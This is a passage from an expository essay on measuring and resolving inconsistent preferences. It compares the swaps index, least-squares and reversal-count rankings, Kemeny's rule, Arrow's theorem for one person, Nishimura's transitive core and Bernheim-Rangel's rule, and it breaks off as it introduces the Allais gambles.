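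So the better index depends on what causes the mistakes. The swaps index ranks Y and Z partly by choices from menus where X is better than both. This helps if people's second choices reflect their preferences, but hurts if those choices reflect impulses. Both indices can fail when people overlook good options. If Ana rarely notices the letter offering her job A, she will rarely choose A, even if it's her favourite.

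We could instead fit a model that includes attention or another source of mistakes. Akgün and Gerasimou extend the Houtman-Maks idea to any model by counting how many choices have to change for the model to fit. But a flexible model often has too many versions that fit perfectly. For four choices with the same pattern as Ana's, they found 12 such versions of a model in which people first shortlist options, and 11 and 6 of two models of limited attention. When no ranking fully explained a person's choices in their data, there was typically one nearest ranking, which fits less well but leaves less doubt about the answer.

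Masatlioglu and Vu also object to the index's scores. In another example, one person deliberates 95% of the time and the other 90%, yet the first gets a worse score (about 0.056, compared with 0.044). This seems less of a problem to me than it does to them, since

 the first person's impulses favour the worst option and the second person's favour the second best. The first makes fewer mistakes but worse ones, and the swaps index counts how many better options people pass over, not how often they deliberate.

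### Indifference or inconsistency?

Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, raise a more basic objection. Suppose Ana is indifferent between two jobs and tosses a coin whenever she has to choose. Whichever job a ranking puts first, she rejects it half the time. So her swaps index is 1/2, the highest possible value for two options, even though there is nothing inconsistent about being indifferent.

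A person with a cycle can even get a better score than someone who is nearly indifferent. In their example, the nearly indifferent person chooses with probabilities proportional to the values 20 for X, 19 for Y and 18 for Z. The person with the cycle chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, each 70% of the time. The swaps for the three pairs add up to about 1.45 for the nearly indifferent person's best ranking and 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.3 for the other person's. The person with the cycle still has the lower total if we include choices from all three options.

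Apesteguia and Ballester point out in an appendix that if we allow any ties, complete indifference explains every set of choices, and the index is always zero. They therefore suggest allowing ties only when the options have measurable features, such as quantities of goods, and requiring that more of everything is strictly better. A coin-tosser can then score zero, as long as neither option is better in every respect. This works for baskets of food, but Ana's jobs may not have features that everyone would want more of.

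Allowing ties also makes the search longer. Ten options have about 28 times as many rankings with ties allowed as without them.

Ok and Tserenjigmid propose a different measure. For each threshold between 0 and 1, they count an option as chosen if the person picks it at least that fraction as often as the most popular option on the menu. They then check whether some transitive, possibly incomplete preferences explain the resulting choices. The score is the share of thresholds at which such preferences exist. The coin-tosser scores 1 because they exist at every threshold. For the person with the 70% cycle, the less popular option in each pair is chosen 3/7 as often as the other, so the choices form a cycle at every threshold above 3/7. Judged on pairs alone, this person scores 3/7.

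This measure gives only a score, so it can't replace the swaps index for finding the nearest ranking. It also has the opposite weakness, because it gives a perfect score to someone who cares about the options but makes so many mistakes that they choose each one equally often.

An even split can mean indifference, frequent mistakes or an inability to compare the options. We need more information to tell these apart. In an example that Ok and Tserenjigmid take from Tversky, a traveller is evenly split between trips to Paris and Rome, and remains so after the Paris trip becomes $1 cheaper. If the traveller had been indifferent, the discount should have led them to choose Paris.

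The objection is a bigger problem for the score than for the ranking. When someone chooses two options equally often, the two possible rankings of them tie, which reasonably describes indifference. But if an indifferent person happens to choose one option 11 times in 20, the index gives a single ranking because of one extra choice made by chance.

### Do the indices agree about who is consistent?

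Chen and colleagues compared the Afriat, Houtman-Maks, money pump and minimum cost indices for 1,055 supermarket customers in southern China. They computed each index from the customers' purchases of meat and vegetables over 24 months, and again from 22 decisions they had each customer make about dividing tokens between two accounts, only one of which would pay out.

Within each setting, the indices mostly ranked people's consistency similarly, with rank correlations that averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.58 to 0.99. But people's consistency in the experiment was not significantly correlated with their consistency in the supermarket on any of the four indices. The average Afriat efficiency was almost the same in both settings, at 94.1% and 94.6%, but different people scored high in each.

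The type of decision explains part of this. In a second experiment with 302 other customers, consistency in decisions about risk had a correlation of 0.41 with consistency in decisions about sharing money with someone else, and 0.31 with consistency in decisions about food. In the supermarket, correlations between consistency in different periods were only 0.11 to 0.19.

Supermarket choices also looked more random. Chen and colleagues shuffled each person's spending shares across their budgets many times and checked whether the real choices were more consistent than at least 95% of the shuffled ones. This was true for 77% of people in the experiment but only 23% in the supermarket. Prices, seasons and a household's needs change over two years, so some of the apparent inconsistency may come from treating changing preferences as fixed.

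The study compared scores, not rankings, and didn't include the swaps index. Two indices can both put someone 5% away from consistency and still rank the options differently. Carpentiere, Giarlotta and Watson (2023), in *A rational measure of irrationality*, criticize a simple distance between patterns of choice for a similar reason. This distance counts, menu by menu, the options chosen in only one of the two patterns, but ignores which options they are. If both patterns have exactly one choice from each menu, the distance is twice the number of menus on which they differ, so replacing the best option with the second best counts as much as replacing it with the worst.

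## Which good properties can a method have at once?

Different distances can give different rankings, and a person's preferences or choices often don't show which distance is right. Another way to compare methods is to list the properties a good method should have and check which methods have them, as theorists do with voting rules. niplav does this for the reversal count, which picks the rankings that overturn the fewest preferences, and for the least-squares fit, which gives each option a score. niplav's version of least squares sets the strength of every preference to 1.

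| Property | Reversal count | Least squares |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves a ranking without ties unchanged | yes | yes |
| Fast with many options | no | yes |
| Always gives a single answer | no | yes, if we allow ties |
| Keeps every consistent part | no | no |
| Keeps a better group on top | yes | not always |

The last entry is a question mark in niplav's own table. niplav conjectured that the answer was yes, but a counterexample below shows that it is no.

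### Consistent preferences and single answers

If someone already has a ranking without ties, the reversal count returns it because it is the only ranking at distance zero. Least squares also keeps the order, since options that beat more of the others get higher scores, but it can change the strengths. If someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z and X to Z, each with strength 1, the scores are 2/3, 0 and −2/3, so the fitted strength of X over Z is 4/3 rather than 1.

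Neither result extends to every kind of consistent preference. If Ana is indifferent between two jobs, niplav's search for the fewest reversals returns two rankings, one for each order of the jobs, because its rankings can't include ties. If we use real strengths, least squares can reorder consistent preferences, as in the earlier example where a strong preference for Y over Z put Y ahead of X.

Least squares gives a single answer partly because of a convention. When no comparison connects two groups of jobs, the formula in niplav's program makes the scores in each group average zero. This produces one ranking of all the jobs, but the order of jobs from different groups doesn't reflect any preference of Ana's.

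When the reversal count returns several rankings, *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* suggests treating them as voters, or as rival ethical theories, and combining them. The Borda count is one way to do this, but it doesn't help Ana because her three jobs tie again with 3 points each.

### Keeping a better group on top

Suppose Ana prefers every job in one city to every job in another, but her preferences among the jobs within each city are inconsistent. A sensible ranking should put every job in the first city above every job in the second.

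niplav proves that the reversal count always does this. If a ranking put a job from the worse city above one from the better city, there would have to be a place where a worse-city job came directly above a better-city job. Exchanging those two neighbours would affect no other pair and would save one reversal, so the ranking couldn't have been the nearest. The same argument works if we weight reversals by strength.

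For least squares, niplav had only computer checks, which found no exception among all possible sets of preferences over up to five options, or in random samples with up to 13 options.

The conjecture is true if Ana has a strict preference in every pair. Suppose the better city has p jobs and the worse city has q. A job in the better city beats all q jobs in the worse city and loses to at most p − 1 jobs in its own, so its margins add up to at least q − p + 1. A job in the worse city loses to all p jobs in the better city and beats at most q − 1 in its own, so its margins add up to at most q − p − 1. With every pair compared, a higher total means a higher score, so every job in the better city ranks above every job in the worse one.

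The conjecture fails when some comparisons are missing. Take four top jobs, four middle jobs and two others, J and K. Ana prefers each top job to each middle job, each middle job to J, and all nine other jobs to K. She has no view on the remaining pairs. Her preferences contain no cycle, and K is clearly the worst job. But if we set K's score to 0, the least-squares scores are:

- 1.56 for each top job
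- 0.70 for each middle job
- −0.04 for J

J scores below K, even though Ana prefers J. When comparisons are missing, an option's score depends on which opponents it faced. K faced the four top jobs and J didn't, and losing to such strong opponents by only 1 raised K's score.

Csató and Rónyai (2015) showed in *Incomplete Pairwise Comparison Matrices and Weighting Methods* that when some ratio judgements are missing, least squares can rank an option below one that it directly beats, even when there is no cycle. Saaty's eigenvector method can do the same. The survey *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications* (2026) concludes from such examples that neither method is ideal for this kind of data.

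One remedy is to fill in the missing comparisons before computing the scores. *How to choose a completion method for pairwise comparison matrices with missing entries* (Csató, 2023) considers filling them in so that the worst inconsistency among any three options is as small as possible, then the second worst, and so on. Csató proves that neither least squares nor the eigenvector method then reverses a direct preference. But his proof covers only preferences without cycles, so it doesn't help with Ana's original problem.

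Comparing every pair also isn't enough if the preferences differ in strength. In the earlier least squares example, the person had compared every pair and preferred X to both of the others, but the method still put Y first.

### Keeping every consistent part

The hardest of niplav's criteria to satisfy is preserving the parts of a person's preferences that are already consistent. Someone might rank all fruit consistently and all dairy products consistently, but have cycles when comparing foods in general. It seems reasonable to want a method to keep their rankings of fruit and of dairy.

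niplav defines a consistent part as a group of options that the person ranks without gaps, ties or cycles, and that we can't enlarge without losing this property. A method passes if every consistent part survives intact in at least one of the rankings it returns.

Ana's consistent parts are the pairs A and B, B and C, and C and A. Each of her three nearest rankings keeps her preferences on two of these pairs. Every preference appears in at least one of the rankings, so the reversal count passes.

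It fails in the earlier example with a fourth job, D, where Ana prefers B and C to D, and D to A. A and B still form a consistent part, because adding either C or D would create a cycle. But the only nearest ranking is B, C, D, A, which reverses her preference for A over B. Least squares also reverses it, giving B and C scores of 1/4, and A and D scores of −1/4.

For some preferences over four options, a method can even lose all of the consistent parts. Such cases seem to be unusual. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* reports that, in random samples with seven options, the reversal count kept 93% of the consistent parts on average. Least squares kept 83%, and its average fell to 70% with ten options. It did worse even though niplav counted a tie as keeping the preference. The reversal count's figure comes from only 1,580 cases, compared with 65,536 for least squares.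 niplav also tested the reversal count on every possible case with up to five options, but some of the published counts and percentages for those cases don't match, so the samples are probably a better guide.

niplav conjectures that as the number of options grows, the share of consistent parts that the reversal count keeps falls towards zero. The samples fit a decline, but they stop at seven options, and there is no proof.

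### Stacked cycles

A different method might keep every consistent part, but niplav proves that it would sometimes have to return an enormous number of rankings. The proof extends the earlier example from ten groups of three to n groups of three. Each group still forms a cycle, and higher groups still beat lower ones.

Every consistent part contains exactly two options from each group. It can't contain all three, because they form a cycle, and if it contained fewer than two, we could add another. There are three ways to choose two options from a group, so there are 3ⁿ consistent parts.

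A ranking can keep at most two of the three preferences in each cycle, so it can contain at most 2ⁿ of the consistent parts. Covering all of them therefore takes at least

3ⁿ / 2ⁿ = (3/2)ⁿ

rankings. With two cycles, there are nine consistent parts and each ranking contains at most four, so we need at least three rankings.

| Cycles | Options | Consistent parts | Rankings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
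| 2 | 6 | 9 | at least 3 |
| 10 | 30 | 59,049 | at least 58 |
| 20 | 60 | about 3.5 billion | at least 3,326 |
| 50 | 150 | about 7 × 10²³ | at least 638 million |

No method that keeps every consistent part can be fast either if it has to list the rankings one by one, because writing them all out would take too long. For stacked cycles, the method could instead give a short description of the rankings, which all keep the groups in order and overturn any one preference in each group. niplav suspects that some preferences allow no such short description, but hasn't found an example.

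### Is the criterion too strong?

niplav calls the criterion "quite strong", and it asks for more than the example of fruit and dairy can justify. Fruit and dairy have no members in common, so one ranking can keep both parts, for instance by listing all the fruit in order and then all the dairy. This works for any number of parts that don't overlap. The impossibility result depends on thousands of overlapping parts that each combine one preference from every cycle. Ana's confusion about one group of jobs has nothing to do with her confusion about the next, so it's hard to see why every combination should appear in the answer.

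We could ask instead that every individual preference survive in at least one ranking, but this criterion is far too weak. Two rankings satisfy it for any number of stacked cycles, as long as they overturn different preferences in each cycle. Even an arbitrary ranking and its reverse satisfy it together, because every strict preference agrees with one of the two.

Protecting only large parts wouldn't avoid the impossibility, since each consistent part of the stacked cycles contains two-thirds of the options. It would remove another oddity, though. In the example with four jobs, A and B form a separate part only because Ana's preference for A over B conflicts with what she thinks about both C and D. If her cycles come from errors, that conflict is a reason to doubt the preference rather than protect it.

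A better criterion might protect only the areas where a person has good reason to trust their own judgement. Someone who has eaten fruit every day for 40 years probably knows which fruit they like. To identify these areas, we'd need to know more about the person than the pattern of their preferences.

### Adding another job

We would also like the order of two options not to depend on which other options we happen to include. Least squares, now using the real strengths of Ana's preferences, ranked her three jobs A, C, B. Suppose she gets an offer from D, which she finds exactly as good as A and as good as C, but $4,000 a year worse than B. With four jobs, each score is the sum of a job's margins divided by four:

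- s(A) = (6 − 1 + 0)/4 = 5/4
- s(B) = (−6 + 2 + 4)/4 = 0
- s(C) = (−2 + 1 + 0)/4 = −1/4
- s(D) = (0 − 4 + 0)/4 = −1

B now ranks above C, although Ana hasn't changed her mind about either. D adds another indirect comparison between them, because she rates B 4 better than D and D level with C. If D withdraws its offer, C moves back above B.

Weighted reversal cost keeps the order A, B, C here, but adding a near-duplicate option can change the result. According to Electowiki's *Kemeny–Young method*, adding a near-copy of one candidate can make a different candidate win under Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest total disagreements with the voters. If we ignore the strengths of Ana's preferences, there is a three-way tie. If C then advertises its job twice, the ranking A, B, C overturns two preferences, one for each copy of C, while B, C, A still overturns only A over B, so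 the tie breaks in favour of B.

Using strengths makes the method less sensitive to copies of an option, but enough copies can still change the result. The ranking A, B, C has a penalty of 1 for each copy of C, while B, C, A has a penalty of 6 however many copies there are. With seven copies, A falls from first place to last. Least squares puts B first with only five copies.

Every method that turns cycles into rankings can have some effect of this kind. Suppose the order of two jobs in the answer depended only on Ana's preference between those two. If the method leaves consistent preferences unchanged, it must put A above B for someone who ranks the jobs A, B, C. It would then put A above B for everyone who prefers A to B, including Ana. By the same reasoning, it would put B above C and C above A for her, but no ranking can do all three.

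### Arrow's theorem inside one person

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result about groups in 1951. With at least three options and at least two voters, no rule for combining the voters' rankings meets all of these conditions:

- Ordering: for every possible combination of voters' rankings, the rule returns a complete and transitive ranking, with ties allowed.
- Unanimity: if every voter prefers X to Y, X ranks above Y.
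- Independence: the order of X and Y depends only on how the voters rank X and Y.
- No dictator: there is no voter whose strict preferences always prevail.

The theorem also applies to one person if we treat their criteria as the voters (see Steedman and Krause 1986, *Goethe's Faust, Arrow's Possibility Theorem and the Individual Decision-Taker*, listed in Vienneau 2010). In May's experiment, for example, the voters are intelligence, beauty and wealth, and their majority preferences form a cycle. Kemeny's rule and the Borda count avoid such cycles by violating independence.

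Some of Arrow's conditions are less convincing for criteria than for people. A dictator is unfair to the other citizens, but Ana isn't being unfair to anyone if she ignores pay. She could let one criterion decide and use the others only to break ties. But if she cared so little about the others, she probably wouldn't have had a cycle in the first place.

Independence is also harder to defend for one person than for a group. A rule that satisfies it and uses only rankings can't take account of how much each voter cares. That makes some sense for a group, since it's hard to tell whether one citizen's preference is stronger than another's. But Ana can compare a gain in prestige with a gain in pay, at least roughly. If she put a dollar value on each job's prestige and added it to the salary, each job's total wouldn't depend on the other jobs, so adding D wouldn't change the order of B and C.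 However, comparing every pair by these totals would never produce a cycle, so Ana must be comparing at least some pairs differently.

The ordering condition has two parts. The first is that the rule must handle every possible combination of rankings. A person's criteria are less varied than a nation's voters, because the pay criterion, for example, will never rank a lower salary above a higher one. But cycles can still arise, since jobs can combine pay, prestige and commuting time in almost any way, and May easily designed partners who produced a cycle.

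The other part, that the result must be a ranking, seems more reasonable for a person than for a group. In Arrow's framework, as Levi (1982) describes it, society's evaluation takes the same form as each citizen's. Levi discusses the economist James Buchanan's objection that it is a mistake to expect this of society, because society isn't a being with values of its own. Ana does have values of her own, and she has to choose one job. But she can do that without ranking all the others, so the condition may be too strong even for her.

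Unanimity is hard to reject in either case, because if A is better than B by every criterion that matters to Ana, she has no reason to rank B higher.

### What makes Kemeny's rule special?

If we give up independence, we can ask for other properties instead. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, proved that Kemeny's rule is the only one with three properties:

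- Neutrality: the rule treats all the options alike.
- Consistency: if two separate groups of voters have at least one winning ranking in common, the winning rankings for everyone together are exactly the ones they share.
- The Condorcet property: if a majority prefers X to Y, no winning ranking puts Y directly above X. If the vote between two neighbours is tied, the rule accepts them in either order.

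"Consistency" here describes how the rule handles separate groups of voters, not whether anyone's preferences contain a cycle.

The Borda count has the first two properties but not the third. Suppose three of Ana's criteria rank the options X, Y, Z and the other two rank them Y, Z, X. X beats both Y and Z by three criteria to two, so Kemeny's rule puts it first. But the Borda count puts Y first, with 7 points to X's 6.

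The first step of the proof shows that the winning rankings can depend only on the majority margins. Take two sets of voters with the same margin in every pair, and add a third set whose margins exactly cancel them. Combining the third set with either of the others produces a tie in every pair, so the rule accepts every ranking. By consistency, all three sets together must have the same winning rankings as the first set alone, and also as the second alone, so the first two sets must have the same winning rankings.

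Young and Levenglick then show that even if we weaken the Condorcet property to cover only options that tie with every other option, just three rules remain: Kemeny's rule, the rule that reverses Kemeny's rankings, and the rule that always accepts every ranking.

For one person, consistency would mean that if pay and prestige together support a ranking, and commuting time and colleagues together support the same one, then all four criteria together should support it too. This property applies only to whole rankings. Young and Levenglick also prove that no rule for picking just the best option can have both the consistency and Condorcet properties. If Ana had many criteria, Kemeny's rule could put A first for each of two separate groups of them, with the other jobs in different orders, and still put another job first for all the criteria together, which is awkward if she only wants to know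 which job to take.

The theorem also requires each criterion to provide a full ranking and ignores how large the differences are. *Consistent ranking* points out that Kemeny's rule gives the same weight to a voter's preference between two options whether they are next to each other in the voter's ranking or far apart. The Borda count gives more weight to a preference for a first choice over a last choice than to a preference for a first choice over a second. If one criterion matters twice as much to Ana as the others, we can count it as two voters. But Kemeny's rule can't take into account how much more one job pays than another.

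## Can part of a cycle be left unranked?

Most of the methods so far rank every pair of options, even when a cycle gives us little reason to prefer one order to another. A more cautious approach keeps only the preferences that the cycle doesn't put in doubt and leaves the other pairs unranked. The result is incomplete, so it isn't consistent in the full sense used above. But if it is transitive, the person can rank the remaining pairs later to get a complete ranking.

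### The transitive core

Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, assumes that a person has a true ranking but makes mistakes when choosing, so the preferences we observe may contain cycles. The transitive core is the part of those preferences that Nishimura's method accepts as true. It ranks X at least as high as Y if, for every option Z,

- Z ≽ X implies Z ≽ Y, and
- Y ≽ Z implies X ≽ Z.

X ranks at least as high as Y if everything at least as good as X is also at least as good as Y, and X is at least as good as everything that Y is at least as good as. If this holds, but not with X and Y swapped, X ranks strictly above Y. If it holds in neither direction, the two are unranked.

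Equivalently, if Ana prefers X to Y, the core drops this preference only when some third option Z completes a cycle with it, so that Y ≽ Z ≽ X and at least one of those two links is strict. In Ana's cycle, C completes a cycle with her preference for A over B, A does so with B over C, and B does so with C over A, so the core leaves all three options unranked.

Suppose Ana gets a fourth offer, D, which she prefers to all three. No other job is at least as good as D, so nothing can conflict with her preferences for it. The core puts D on top and leaves A, B and C unranked. For the ten stacked groups of three, which had 59,049 nearest rankings, the core puts the groups in order and ranks nothing within them. It is also fast to calculate, because we only have to check each pair against every third option.

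The core can also rank options that the person thought were tied. In the earlier commuting example, Ana ignores differences of 5 minutes or less, so she prefers 30 minutes to 38 but considers 34 tied with both. The core ranks 30 above 34 because 30 beats 38 and 34 doesn't, and it ranks 34 above 38 because 30 beats 38 but not 34. Nishimura proves that the core recovers the whole underlying order if the options vary continuously and their values span more than twice the threshold. If Ana's possible commutes ran only from 30 to 38 minutes, those from 33 to 35 minutes would tie with every other commute, and the core would treat them as equally good.

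For gambles, Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok (2018), in *The Rational Core of Preference Relations*, look for a transitive part that also satisfies the independence axiom.

### Six axioms

Nishimura derives the transitive core from six axioms for rules that take a complete preference relation and return a transitive one, possibly with gaps:

- Prudence: the rule ranks X at least as high as Y only if the person finds X at least as good as Y.
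- Revealed preference: if X ≽ Y and this preference isn't part of any cycle, the rule keeps it.
- Neutrality: renaming the options doesn't change the result.
- Inverse: reversing all the person's preferences reverses the result.
- Downward consistency: if the rule ranks X at least as high as Y, it still does after we remove other options.
- Upward consistency: if the rule ranks X at least as high as Y in every group of three that contains them, it also does so when all the options are present.

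None of these conditions is very hard to satisfy alone. Leaving everything unranked satisfies all except revealed preference, and declaring everything equally good satisfies all except prudence. But when there are at least four possible options, only the transitive core satisfies all six.

The last two axioms do much of the work, because together they let us settle any pair by looking at groups of three. Up to renaming, there are only four cases:

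| Preferences among three options | Transitive core |
|---|---|
| No cycle | unchanged |
| X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X | nothing ranked |
| X over Y, but Z ties with both | X, Z, Y |
| X over Y, Y over Z, but X and Z tie | X above Z, nothing else |

If there is no cycle, the revealed preference axiom requires the rule to keep every preference, and prudence prevents it from adding any. If all three preferences in a cycle are strict, neutrality requires the rule to keep all of them or none. Keeping all of them would violate transitivity, so the rule must keep none.

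In the third case, "X is at least as good as Z" and "Z is at least as good as Y" aren't part of the cycle, so the rule keeps both. The other halves of the two ties are "Z is at least as good as X" and "Y is at least as good as Z". If we reverse all the preferences and swap X and Y, we get the same pattern, so the rule must keep both of these halves or neither. Keeping both would make Y at least as good as X, which would violate prudence, so the rule keeps neither.

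In the last case, the rule must keep "X is at least as good as Z", since that isn't part of the cycle either. Nishimura adds a fourth option to show that the rule can keep nothing else. If it kept more, then with that option added it would have to rank a pair from a cycle whose links are all strict. The result is still strange, because the core discards both of the person's definite preferences and turns their one tie into a strict ranking.

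Upward consistency matters most when there are long cycles. In the earlier example, a person ranks five jobs consistently, except that they prefer the last to the first. Every one of their ten preferences is part of some cycle, so a rule that discarded all such preferences would return nothing, yet it would satisfy the five axioms other than upward consistency. The transitive core keeps the three preferences among the second, third and fourth jobs, because no single job conflicts with any of them.

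### Is the core close to the person's preferences?

The transitive core isn't the nearest consistent set of preferences, even if we allow unranked pairs. It leaves Ana's three jobs unranked, which takes 3 edits because it deletes all three arrows. The three nearest rankings take only 2 edits each, as do the three answers that keep one of her preferences and delete the other two. But all six favour some job over another, and the directions of her preferences give us no reason to do that.

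However, if the person has a strict preference in every pair, the core never contradicts a ranking with the fewest reversals. Suppose the core puts X above Y, but a ranking puts Y above X. Swapping X and Y removes the reversal on that pair. The swap can add a reversal involving an option M between them only if the person prefers M to X or Y to M. If they prefer M to X, then by the definition of the core they also prefer M to Y, which the old ranking reversed. If they prefer Y to M, they also prefer X to M, which the old ranking also reversed. The swap corrects one of these old reversals for each new one it adds, so the new ranking has fewer reversals overall.

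The core may keep much less than the nearest ranking does. In the earlier example where Ana prefers B and C to D, and D to A, the single nearest ranking was B, C, D, A, but the core keeps only the preference for C over D.

Nishimura shows that the core also never contradicts the ranking found by counting how many options each option is at least as good as. If the person has a strict preference in every pair, least squares gives the same ranking when every preference has strength 1. With the preferences' actual strengths, least squares can contradict the core, because it can reorder options even when the preferences contain no cycle.

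### Never chosen when the other is available

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, start from choices instead. They rank X above Y if the person never chooses Y when X is available. Unlike Nishimura, they don't assume a true ranking behind the choices.

The main argument for Bernheim and Rangel's rule is that it never overrules a choice, meaning it never ranks another option on a menu above the one the person picked. They also prove that no other rule with this property ranks more pairs. Such a rule can't rank X above Y if the person ever chose Y when X was available, so it can rank X above Y only when theirs does.

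If the data include every finite menu and the person chooses something from each, the rule can't produce a cycle. Suppose it ranked A above B, B above C, and C above A. The person must choose something from the menu of all three. But each option has another ranked above it, and the rule ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the lower one when the higher one is available. The same argument rules out longer cycles. A planner who moves people only to options that this rule ranks higher therefore can't be exploited by a money pump.

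The rule's ranking is still not always transitive. One of their examples has the same pattern as Ana's cycle followed by her choice of A from all three jobs. She never chose B when A was available, or C when B was, so the rule ranks A above B and B above C. But she has chosen A when C was available and C when A was, so the rule doesn't rank A against C. When all three jobs are on offer, A is the only one with no other job ranked above it.

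Without the choice from all three, the proof no longer applies and the rule repeats Ana's cycle, so it can't help with purely pairwise data like hers. Larger menus don't always help either. In an earlier version of *The transitive core* (2014), Nishimura considers a person who will choose any option that a chain of preferences connects to all the others on the menu. The person with the five jobs would then be willing to take any of them from the full menu, so Bernheim and Rangel's rule would rank none of them, while the transitive core still ranks the middle three.

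The rule can also allow for the way a choice is presented. Suppose Ana follows one ranking when the recruiter's letters open with salaries, and another when they open with job titles. The rule then puts X above Y exactly when both rankings do. Bernheim and Rangel also let an analyst exclude choices that seem to be poor guides to a person's welfare. This can allow the rule to rank more of the options, but the analyst has to decide which of the letters misled Ana.

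### One record, three answers

Apesteguia and Ballester give an example in which these two rules and the swaps index, which counts the better-ranked options a person passed over, all disagree. It has a parameter α for how rare some of the choices are. With α = 0.05, 100 choices look like this:

| Menu | Choice | Times |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | X | 45 |
| Y and Z | Y | 45 |
| X, Y and Z | Y | 5 |
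| X and Z | Z | 5 |

The swaps index gives the ranking X, Y, Z, which has 10 swaps, 5 from the menu of three and 5 from the menu of X and Z. Any ranking that puts Y above X or Z above Y has at least 45 swaps.

Bernheim and Rangel's rule puts Z above X, because the person never chose X when Z was available. It also puts Y above Z and leaves X and Y unranked relative to each other. The only full ranking that agrees with this is Y, Z, X, which has 45 swaps.

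The transitive core is defined on a preference relation, so we first convert the choices into one. If we treat two options as tied whenever the person has chosen each of them with the other available, then X and Y tie, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. This is the last case in the table of three-option patterns, so the core ranks Y above X and leaves the other two pairs unranked.

The swaps index uses how often the person makes each choice, so the 90 choices from the first two menus outweigh the other 10. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, a single choice is enough to block a ranking, so it doesn't matter that the person had only 10 opportunities to choose X over Z. The transitive core uses the pattern of preferences across all three options, but only after the conversion has turned 45 choices of X and 5 of Y into a tie.

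That conversion seems to be the weak point. If we use the majority of choices from menus that contain both options, X beats Y by 45 to 5, and we get a strict cycle. The core then ranks nothing, as it does if we use only the pairwise choices. So the core contradicts the swaps ranking here only if we count a 45-to-5 split as indifference.

If the 10 rare choices are slips, the right ranking is probably X, Y, Z. If they are reliable and the person faced the other menus more often by chance, the 45 choices of X over Y are one piece of evidence repeated 45 times, and the swaps ranking looks less convincing. We can't tell which is true from the frequencies alone.

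### Unranked or equally good?

We could also declare all the options in a cycle equally good, but that is a much stronger claim than leaving them unranked. Nishimura's 2014 version points out that an unranked pair leaves room for further evidence, while calling two options equal is a definite claim about their value.

The difference matters as soon as the pay changes. If B and C are equally good for Ana, then C with an extra $1 a year should be better than B. But she prefers B to C by $2,000, so if we treated them as equally good, an extra $1 would reverse a clear preference.

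To apply the transitive core instead, we can treat each job at each level of pay as a separate option, and assume that the strengths of Ana's preferences don't depend on how much she earns. The core ranks one job above the other only when Ana's direct comparison of A and B agrees with her indirect comparison through C. At current pay, A is worth $6,000 more than B to her in the direct comparison, but $3,000 less in the indirect one. So the core ranks A above B only if A's pay rises by at least $3,000, and B above A only if A's pay falls by at least $6,000.

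Between those two points is a range of $9,000 in which the core doesn't rank A and B. The other two pairs have ranges of the same width:

| Pair | Core ranks the first job higher if its pay rises by | Core ranks the second job higher if the first job's pay falls by |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| B and C | $7,000 | $2,000 |
| C and A | $8,000 | $1,000 |

This is also the amount the recruiter could take from Ana in one circuit of the money pump. So the core of the larger set depends on the strengths of her preferences, although the core of the three jobs alone does not. If the three strengths had added up to only $90, the core would leave a pair unranked over a range of $90, and a small raise would usually be enough to rank the pair.

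### When caution gives no advice

An incomplete result overrules less of what a person thinks, but Ana still has to choose a job. If D beats the others, the core is enough for her to choose D. If she has only A, B and C, the core gives her no way to choose among them, even though she says she would give up $6,000 a year to have A instead of B. A nearest ranking at least gives her an answer, and under the weighted reversal cost there is only one, which is A, then B, then C.

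Gaps don't fully protect her from the money pump either. The core leaves the options in each trade unranked, so it gives her no reason to refuse. She could stop the recruiter by trading only when the core ranks the new option higher, but then she would keep whichever job she started with, even B.

The result can also leave out the rankings the person needs most. For the person with five jobs, one surprising preference for the last job over the first leaves both of those jobs unranked against all the others. The core ranks nothing above the first, second or fifth job, so it doesn't rule out the fifth, even though that job loses to three of the other four. With 1,000 jobs and the same single reversal, the core would keep more than 99% of the preferences and still not rule out the last job.

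Suppose, as before, that the self-torturer has compared every pair of settings and that his preferences follow a smooth scale peaking at setting 200, except that he always prefers a setting to the one just below it. The core does better in this case. If the scale also falls equally fast on both sides of the peak, the core rules out every setting except, at most, 199 to 202. Each mistaken preference involves two neighbouring settings, so it casts doubt only on comparisons nearby.

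The core's formula works only if the person has compared every pair of options. Suppose someone prefers X to Y and Y to Z but has never compared X with Z. There is no cycle, but the formula ranks nothing, because it requires the person to find X at least as good as Z, and they have made no such judgment. Nishimura reports that no rule satisfies all six axioms once the original preferences can have gaps.

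A cautious rule can also be wrong about the pairs it does rank. If A is Ana's favourite but she overlooks its letter whenever B's is in the pile, she will never choose A when B is available. Bernheim and Rangel's rule will then rank B above A. So will the transitive core if her observed preferences are otherwise consistent, because it leaves consistent preferences unchanged. Nishimura acknowledges that both rules can make mistakes like this when attention is limited. Both rules drop a preference only when another one contradicts it, so neither can detect a mistake that Ana makes every time.

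## What is the nearest consistent set when the options are gambles?

Gambles make the problem harder in two ways. Even two outcomes give infinitely many gambles, one for each probability, so no program can search through every ranking. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms also require continuity and independence in addition to a ranking, so a person can be inconsistent without having a cycle.

Someone who dislikes gambling in itself can violate continuity. Suppose a person prefers job A to job B and job B to job C, but prefers B for certain to any gamble between A and C, even one with a 99.99% chance of A. Set A's utility to 1 and C's to 0. A gamble with probability p of A then has expected utility p, so B's utility must exceed every p below 1 and therefore be at least 1. But the person prefers A to B, so B's utility must also be less than 1.

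If we set B's utility to 0.99, we overturn the person's preference for B over every gamble with more than a 99% chance of A, which is infinitely many preferences. If we set it to 1, the only preference that changes among these comparisons is the one for A over B, which becomes a tie. Counting changes therefore favors treating A and B as equally good. But the preferences we kept all come from one attitude to risk, and the person may care more about their preference for A over B. According to niplav, von Neumann and Morgenstern saw that their continuity axiom rules out any separate "utility of gambling".

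### The Allais choices

The best-known violation of independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who published it in 1953. It uses four gambles:

| Gamble | Nothing | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | – | 100% | – |
| G2 | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| G3 | 89% | 11% | – |
| G4 | 90% | – | 10% |

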